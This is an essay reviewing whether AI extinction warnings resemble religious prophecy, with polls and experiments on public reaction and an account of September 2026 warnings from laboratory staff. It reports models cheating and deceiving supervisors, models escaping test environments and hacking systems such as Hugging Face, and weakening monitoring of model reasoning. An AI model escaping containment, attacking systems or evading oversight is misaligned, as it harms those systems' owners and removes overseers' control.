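If the claims about AI belong with the prophecies on Thelot's list, the record is more than 200 failures and no successes. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of thumb adds one to the successes and two to the total, which would give the next prediction a chance of about 1 in 202, or half a percent. But the rule assumes that the cases are alike and independent, and these weren't. The Puritan minister Cotton Mather supplied three of the dates (1697, 1716 and 1736). In Germany, Michael Stifel, a mathematician and former monk who had become a Lutheran pastor, calculated that Judgement Day would begin at eight in the morning on 19 October 1533. His failure is a good reason not to calculate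 dates from the Bible, but much weaker evidence against predictions based on how computers behave.

Past scares about technology and pollution give a very different figure. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases in which governments had allegedly regulated something harmless, and found that only four met their definition of a false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria were questionable and that they had counted many highly uncertain risks as real. Even if Hansen and colleagues were right about every case, they studied only warnings that led to regulation and then attracted complaints, so their figure doesn't show what share of all warnings are true. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that the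 European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings mostly describe the opposite mistake of failing to act on a warning. Those reports were meant to draw lessons from such failures, so they don't give a rate either.

Another option is to consider only warnings of vast disaster that many relevant experts supported, as Will Petillo does in a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post. He lists four such warnings. Fears that population would outgrow the food supply were wrong. The damage to the ozone layer was real, and countries acted in time. Climate change would probably have been disastrous without action, and nuclear war was a real danger and still is. Petillo concludes that such warnings are usually right and that the world is still here because people listened.

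He admits that he was working from memory, and people tend to remember the warnings where the experts proved right. It is also hard to tell a disaster that people prevented from one that was never coming. The ozone layer is his best case, because British scientists found a hole in it over Antarctica two years before governments agreed to limit the gases responsible. Nobody can take a similar measurement of how close the world came to nuclear war. AI researchers disagree about extinction far more than chemists eventually did about ozone, so it isn't clear that AI belongs on his list either.

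Any record of extinction warnings also has a survivorship problem. If one of them had been correct, nobody would be here to record it. Similarly, a survey of Russian roulette players would find that all of them had survived every game, however dangerous the gun. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

*Memetic Judo #1* rightly makes this point, but the point only weakens one argument against the AI warnings. It isn't evidence for them, since anyone predicting human extinction could say the same, however weak their reasons. It also doesn't excuse failed prophecies like William Miller's, because his followers expected to see Christ return. Disasters that fall short of extinction also leave witnesses, so people can check the record of those who predicted them. In 1898, for example, the Polish banker Jan Bloch correctly warned that modern rifles would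 drive the armies of the next great war into trenches and that the war would ruin the countries that fought it.

The record supports a figure of either half a percent or well above 50 percent, depending on which warnings one includes. Someone who groups AI with the prophecies assumes that the reasons people give for worrying about it are no better than Stifel's arithmetic. The only way to check that assumption is to examine those reasons.

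### How the AI claims differ from prophecy

People who make the AI claims usually explain how the change would come about, so others can check their reasoning for mistakes, which they can't do with John of Patmos's prophecy that the stars would fall to earth. *The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. One of its reasons is that giving a machine ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips, whereas human brains can't grow much without a wider birth canal. A critic could reply that the extra chips may help less and less, as Thorstad expects.

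Many of the AI forecasts are also conditional, like Jonah's prophecy but unlike Miller's. But this can make them impossible to test. If governments permanently stopped all work on superintelligence, nobody would find out whether Yudkowsky and Soares had been right.

People can test parts of the claims before anyone builds a superintelligence. Good's argument implied that machines would one day be able to help design their successors, which could have proved false. Researchers can also check whether existing models cheat to finish a task or deceive the people supervising them. This partly answers Andreessen. The study *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises, one of which is that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and not science. Nobody can safely test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but a theory can be scientific even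 if its final prediction is too dangerous to test.

Andreessen also sees a contradiction in the warnings, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a badly worded rule could send it off course. The two descriptions are compatible if skill at reaching a goal is separate from judgement about whether the goal is good, as it is in a chess program that can beat any human but cannot evaluate whether chess is worth playing.

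### How they resemble it

Dated forecasts about technology have a poor record, though not always in the same direction.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Henry Adams (1909): progress resembles "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | It didn't. |
| I. J. Good (1962): machines set off an explosion in science in 1978 | They didn't. |
| Herbert Simon (1965): machines can do any work a person can do by 1985 | They couldn't. |
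| Vernor Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years remain. |
| Ray Kurzweil (2005): the singularity in 2045 | He has kept the date. |
| Theodore Modis (2005): internet use levels off at about 72 percent | About 92 percent of Americans were online by 2025. |
| Terence Tao (2026): people and AI prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050 | They proved it a month later. |

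Adams, an American historian, got his date by extrapolating the growth of coal production and then applying the same law to human thought. Fisher and Severini use the forecast by Modis, a physicist and long-standing critic of Kurzweil, to show that sceptics can also trust a curve too much.

AI forecasters have changed their predicted dates, as the Millerites did when they moved theirs from March 1844 to October. By 1965 Good had replaced his forecast of 1978 with a looser one, some time before 2000. But some AI researchers, including Hinton, have also moved their dates earlier, which a prophet whose date has passed cannot do. This suggests that the researchers were responding to something other than a missed date.

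The more troubling likeness is the habit of treating all evidence as confirmation. When nothing visible happened on 22 October 1844, some Millerites decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven. Someone who fears AI can likewise treat a model's cheating as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it has learned to hide. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite Yudkowsky's suggestion that clear signs of human-level AI might appear only within two years of its arrival, in which case a lack of signs is not very reassuring.

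A model that doesn't cheat may be hiding something, but its behaviour is still evidence. By the laws of probability, if cheating would raise someone's estimate of the danger, not cheating must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if the test is easy to fool. Likewise, a sceptic who would have taken a machine's failure at mathematics as evidence that machines can't think must take its success as at least some evidence that they can.

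### Critics who examine the arguments

The most useful criticism hardly depends on how religious the claims sound. Bareis and colleagues studied what researchers take for granted when they write about AI and human extinction. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and off-topic papers left 81, and at least two team members read each one.

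Bareis and colleagues found three main weaknesses in the papers. Many treat machines as rivals of people and assume that better performance will eventually give machines consciousness or a will of their own, without explaining how. Many also make numerical predictions with little evidence. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another suggests that using language models as agents could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues think such precise figures make the writers look like experts on something that nobody can calculate. Finally, almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues offer readers a checklist, with questions such as whether the writers stand to gain from drawing attention to AI.

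The criticism of the numbers is convincing, because estimates that far apart can't all rest on good evidence. The point about consciousness matters less, since Good's argument requires a machine that can design machines, whether or not it feels anything. Leaving out chips and money is a serious fault in a paper that gives a date, but a much smaller one in a paper about what a superintelligence would do if it existed. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that deserve priority. That goes further than their method allows, because an assumption that an author hasn't defended may still be true. They also admit that critics of the field seem to publish outside the journals they searched, and their search ended before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

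Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, set aside whether AI will be good or bad and ask why people expect it to transform society at all. They think the dispute is really about the history of technology, and that it depends on three questions that nobody can settle scientifically:

- Can anything that isn't alive be intelligent, and how would people know?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast technology?
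- Will new ideas keep outpacing the bottlenecks that hold progress back?

The quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis shows how hard the last question is to answer. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees S-curves, which start in the same way and then flatten. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. An S-curve that starts at the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31, and hardly anyone could tell the two apart using real data. After ten years the difference is obvious, at 1,024 against 506, but by then a forecast is no longer much use.

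Fisher and Severini also object to the surveys that Nick Bostrom used in 2014 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, because people who think the question is silly are less likely to answer it. In one survey, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. This shows how the origin of a belief can be evidence, since selecting respondents this way would make a high level of agreement among them likely whether or not they were right.

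Their three questions are easier to answer than they suggest. Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require a definition of intelligence, and growth doesn't have to continue forever to transform society, since an S-curve could flatten far above the human level. They are right that believing in an *inevitable* transformation requires confidence about all three. They say this takes "a sort of faith in technology", and Bareis and colleagues complain of "almost messianic confidence" in some papers. Both criticisms would be just as strong without the religious words.

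One newer group of warnings bears little resemblance to prophecy, since they involve no sudden takeover or final battle. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, expects manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment to build up slowly until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues think people may lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines take over more of the work. People who dismiss the apocalyptic warnings for resembling prophecy can't dismiss these for the same reason.

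In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises these scenarios on other grounds. He thinks they leave out how people would respond. Each harm makes the others worse, but nothing counteracts the harms, and the public mostly watches. Historically, people who lost their livelihoods to machines have fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, so a single worldwide decline seems unlikely to him.

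This is a sound objection to how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but it isn't very comforting. The machine-breakers lost, as Jedlička more or less concedes when he says their direct impact was often short-lived. A violent struggle over AI could also itself be a disaster. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have usually recovered from the troubles that new technologies brought, but that doesn't guarantee they will recover from machines more intelligent than people.

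Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" might come first, a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. He thinks talk of salvation or extinction could help cause it by persuading some people to speed up AI development and others to resist it. If the resistance succeeded, the technological singularity might never happen, and the warnings would probably be counted as failed predictions.

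## What does apocalyptic talk about AI do to public opinion?

Jedlička's forecast assumes that talk of salvation or extinction changes what ordinary people want. Researchers have begun to test this with experiments, and pollsters have asked the public about extinction many times since 2023. Such talk could affect belief, worry or action, and the results are easy to misread because one doesn't always lead to another. People may believe that AI could kill everyone without worrying about it, much as most people know they will die but seldom think about it, or they may worry a great deal and do nothing.

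In one survey, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction did not name it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the survey of 3,008 registered American voters by The Argument, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did name AI. So about one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so there may be no real difference. Voters could name only two top issues, so someone could care about AI and still put rent and health care first.

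### How the question changes the answer

Other polls seem to show that far more than 27 percent of Americans fear extinction. YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults about it in 2023. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, draws on a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. Politico commissioned another poll in mid-September 2026, days after an AI researcher's resignation over safety made headlines. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency's Chinese service, breaks down the results in detail. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of that month.

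| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Whether they are concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46 percent very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53 percent very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27 percent likely |
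| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17 percent almost certain, 46 percent large or moderate, 15 percent small, 7 percent none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Whether they are concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73 percent very or somewhat concerned |

One person could consistently give several of these answers. A woman who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent might call that a moderate risk and say she was concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival, but she wouldn't say that extinction was likely. She would be part of the worried majority in the two September polls but not in The Argument's poll. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented Politico's result as a measure of fear, although the question was about the size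 of a risk.

Wording can't explain all the differences, because the polls also used different samples, and the September warnings came between The Argument's poll and the two later ones. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question.

Some respondents probably hadn't thought much about the question before. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61 percent of people in the Yahoo survey also thought AI would likely keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Since 53 and 61 add up to 114, at least 14 percent must have called both outcomes likely. The two answers can both be true, because a machine less intelligent than humans could still do enormous damage if it controlled missiles. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different scenario,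 and some people may say "likely" to most things a pollster suggests.

Adding a condition to a poll question also affects the answers. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". People could agree with that and still expect safeguards to work.

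Support for pausing AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico's pollster asked whether companies should pause the development of more advanced AI or continue it, and 48 percent chose a pause while 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These majorities are large, but people can agree with a pollster without having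 to act on their answer.

Present harms worry more people than extinction does. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent more about AI agents acting on their own.

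### Do doomsday stories distract people from present harms?

Some critics of apocalyptic talk fear that it makes people ignore the harm AI is already doing, an idea known as the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which held that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

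Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives do distract people, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. A second group read about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times* to keep the style constant.

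Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

Reading the doomsday headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about a fifteenth of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 could have been chance.

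If the doomsday headlines had distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, readers of the headlines instead rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for three or four to pass the usual statistical test by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value for the drop was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 in the same rating, too small to distinguish from zero.

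This is good evidence against one version of the hypothesis, that reading about extinction immediately makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. The experiments are weaker evidence against the version that worried *Nature* and the Lords. People can rate every risk as serious, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, and extinction could take up more of both without changing any reader's ratings. Hoes states the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

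### What an article or a talk can change

Longer material might affect opinion more than headlines do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. To check that reading could change opinions within a single session, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 readers, who had all passed a reading test, answered questions before and after reading the packet.

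Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors. A factor of 10 in favour of a change means the answers were ten times more probable if the packet changed opinions than if it didn't. The factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change.

| Question | Evidence after the Doomsday packet |
|---|---|
| Is AI good or bad for society? | More negative: 147,324 to 1 for a change |
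| Can testing make AI safe? | Less confident: 37 to 1 for a change |
| How responsible is the user when AI does harm? | 4.8 to 1 for no change |
| How responsible is the developer? | 3.3 to 1 for no change |
| Will AI replace human workers? (six questions combined) | 7 to 1 for no change |
| How responsible is the AI itself? | Unclear |
| Will people lose control of AI? | Unclear |

Most warnings of extinction are about losing control of AI, yet these readers did not clearly become more likely to expect that. With only 97 participants, a modest change could have gone undetected. The result for society as a whole is the most reliable, because participants answered the same question twice. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, so part of the shift may come from the change in questions.

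The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or of the programs that recommend films and products. About half read versions that described the machines in human terms. In one packet, for example, they read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the counterpart had "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on twelve of thirteen measures and was unclear on the other. Readers seem to have responded to what the articles claimed about AI, and hardly at all to whether they described it in human terms.

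The Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.67, which is lower than another, 2.89, that they call weak.

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised some counterarguments before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could develop it "largely unimpeded".

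The median estimate rose from 50 percent to 70, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent or 60–80 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median therefore jumped 20 points once enough people near the middle of the group moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 percent to 56.9, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

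Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average was 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show that. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed people's sense of how much they had known.

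The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, so it was not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study's before-and-after comparison also leaves out about half of those present. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result, though the paper does report the small rise in the mean alongside the large rise in the median. A bigger problem is that the study had no persuasive sceptic for comparison, so nobody knows whether one would have moved the same people just as far in the other direction.

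Noah Wilson reports a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material, and 79 percent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. But asking people whether they have changed their minds is a poor substitute for comparing their answers before and after, because they can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

Outside experiments, the effect of warnings is harder to see. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At the end of September, after several weeks of warnings in the news, the figure was 53 percent. This question may be a poor way to detect fear of extinction, because many people don't connect AI's effect on the world with their own lives. In a survey around the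 start of April, YouGov (2026) found that 61 percent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own life that much. Anyone who seriously expected to die because of AI would find it hard to say that it would affect their own life only "a little".

### Why alarm seldom leads to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement and are a bad way to start one. They take the risk seriously and want the public to demand regulation. In their view, three features of human psychology get in the way:

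- **Reminders of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and their existing beliefs, so they tend to dismiss the message.
- **Exponential growth.** People underestimate it badly. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and a forecast based on that kind of growth feels unrealistic.
- **No personal connection.** People engage more readily with what they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

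Trippenbach and colleagues take their evidence for these barriers from general psychology, including work on how people talk about cancer and respond to advertising, and hardly any of it concerns AI. Their discussion of nuclear weapons also weakens the case for the first barrier. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it kept reminding viewers of death. They attribute this to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and to many viewers' personal memories of the Second World War. This may be right, but it suggests that the main obstacle is that people can't picture the disaster, rather than that they are afraid to die in it.

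There is some direct evidence on public concern about AI. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement about extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after confiding in a chatbot. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. These figures show that AI had not become a public priority, but they don't show that talk of extinction was the reason.

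Only one of their tests compares messages. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to learn which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The jobs theme ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last.

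The method ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place might still persuade many people if they saw it alone. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. A single odd message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme. Participants in the test didn't have to sign or write anything. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that people in focus groups who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected their own job with politics, so even the winning theme might not get them to act.

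*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post that builds on their argument, contrasts the turnout at protests about AI safety with the much larger crowds at local meetings about new data centres in the United States, which organisers have had to move outdoors. The contrast is real, but it may have little to do with psychology. People who object to a data centre can go to a meeting nearby, and the local council may be able to refuse permission, while it is much less clear where people who fear extinction should take their concern.

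The post also cites the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, for the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation's research but describe concern as steady at around 60 percent. These claims can't both be right unless the figures come from different questions.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests an economic reason for inaction that doesn't depend on fear or bias. In its model, a higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in the distant future, including in measures that would prevent extinction. If the risk is 1 percent a year, a project that produces benefits only after fifty years has about a 60 percent chance of helping anybody. At 5 percent a year, the chance is about 8 percent. The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has checked whether the voters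 in Jain's poll think this way. It also seems less relevant to measures that would work quickly, such as a pause shortly before a dangerous system is finished.

If lack of personal connection is the main barrier, making the danger feel close should help. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., October 2026) tested this on other subjects, using a system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story about their own life in a possible future. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's everyday life. The experiments compared these writers with people who had read an expert's story on the same subject and people who had used the system to write about something unrelated.

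The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the expert's stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would move an average person above about 64 percent of the comparison group. The effects on policy opinions were less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 of a standard deviation, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with writing about something unrelated, support for science funding rose by 0.10, which was not statistically significant. So people can feel that a risk is closer without changing their views much on what should be done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a smaller change for science funding because it divides people more. AI policy may resemble either case, depending on how partisan AI becomes.

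Campaigners may be able to talk about both ordinary harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI. A story that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with catastrophe. However, focus groups are small, and people can approve of a message without acting on it.

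### What nobody has measured

Researchers still have very little evidence on what people do after hearing such warnings. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition for responsible AI development but did not report in the main text of their article how many signed. In the other studies, participants rated, ranked or estimated things, and no researcher checked whether anyone later gave money, went to a meeting or voted differently.

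These experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single session, whereas most Americans have been hearing about AI and extinction on and off since 2023. Months of such talk might build up worry, or people might get used to it and stop listening. A headline's quarter-point effect isn't enough to determine which, since nobody knows whether it lasts until the following week.

Nobody seems to have tested religious wording separately either, by giving people one forecast in two versions, with and without words such as "apocalypse" or "judgement day". The Doomsday packet contained alarming claims, and no group read the same claims in calmer language, so its effect may have come from the claims, the tone or both. The weak effect of human-sounding verbs suggests that wording matters less than critics assume, but those verbs are so common in writing about AI that readers may not notice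 them as they would notice "judgement day". Religious wording might also put off atheists and appeal to Baptists, in which case the average effect across all readers would hide both reactions.

Researchers have studied the hopeful form of apocalyptic talk even less. Hoes and Gilardi's third group read about the benefits of AI, but not about claims that people will live for ever. Apart from 1,500 Britons, nearly all the participants in these experiments were American. If Geraci is right that religion helps explain why Japanese people welcome robots without expecting salvation from them, the same warning might have a different effect in Japan than in the United States.

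## How does apocalyptic talk affect researchers, companies and governments?

People who build AI can do much more about a warning of extinction than the public can, and in September 2026 several of them issued such warnings. Their warnings, and what happened next, are some evidence of whether such talk reflects people's beliefs, recruits staff, attracts money or stops anyone from working.

### September 2026

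During the summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models being tested had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In July, employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 1,100 signatures, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, counts more than 1,300.

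On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about where AI was heading. He recalled a night in 2023 when early results had convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. They spent it at the office, wondering how to alert people. He now had "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, the industry's name for Good's loop. OpenAI watches for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki reported that this was becoming less effective. Mowshowitz (2026) highlights that admission in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki did not think any laboratory could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

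OpenAI itself was moving quickly. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the same day the company reported using 3.1 days of machine work for every day of work by its researchers. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and according to Nolan it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's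 staff had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

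Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development. Pacing, as he described it, did not mean halting any training, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

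### Belief or publicity?

Some people suspected a stunt. paddo records that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. So Coxon had planned the publicity, but someone who thought everyone might die would also have good reason to contact a newspaper first.

A more general suspicion is that warnings advertise the product. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports the sceptics' view that companies mention the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful, and 404 Media describes critics who think it makes the companies seem more valuable. In response, Coxon explains in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he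 had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but he had accused OpenAI as well.

Hubinger's motives are harder to judge because he stayed at Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might be impressed by a machine powerful enough to kill everyone, but presumably not by an admission that the company didn't know how to control it. That admission might still help Anthropic recruit people who care about safety, since it has always presented itself as the careful laboratory. The simplest explanation is that Hubinger believes what he wrote.

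His belief is still a personal estimate. A 10 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1 percent a year.

The number of views isn't evidence that the warning is true. Lichtenberg cites what the economist Timur Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon isn't 16 times more credible than Leike. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference in views. When Leike resigned, few Americans had an opinion about data centres, but by September 2026 most of them opposed having one nearby and were ready to hear bad news about the companies that build them.

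### What surveys of researchers have found

Coxon and Hubinger spoke for their colleagues as well as themselves, and surveys offer a rough check on their claims. In 2022, Nolan notes, the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something as severe. The group repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. The median was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent.

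Researchers don't seem to hold these estimates very firmly. When AI Impacts asked about the same disaster happening because people failed to control AI, the median was higher, at 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent although the group was not. Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied.

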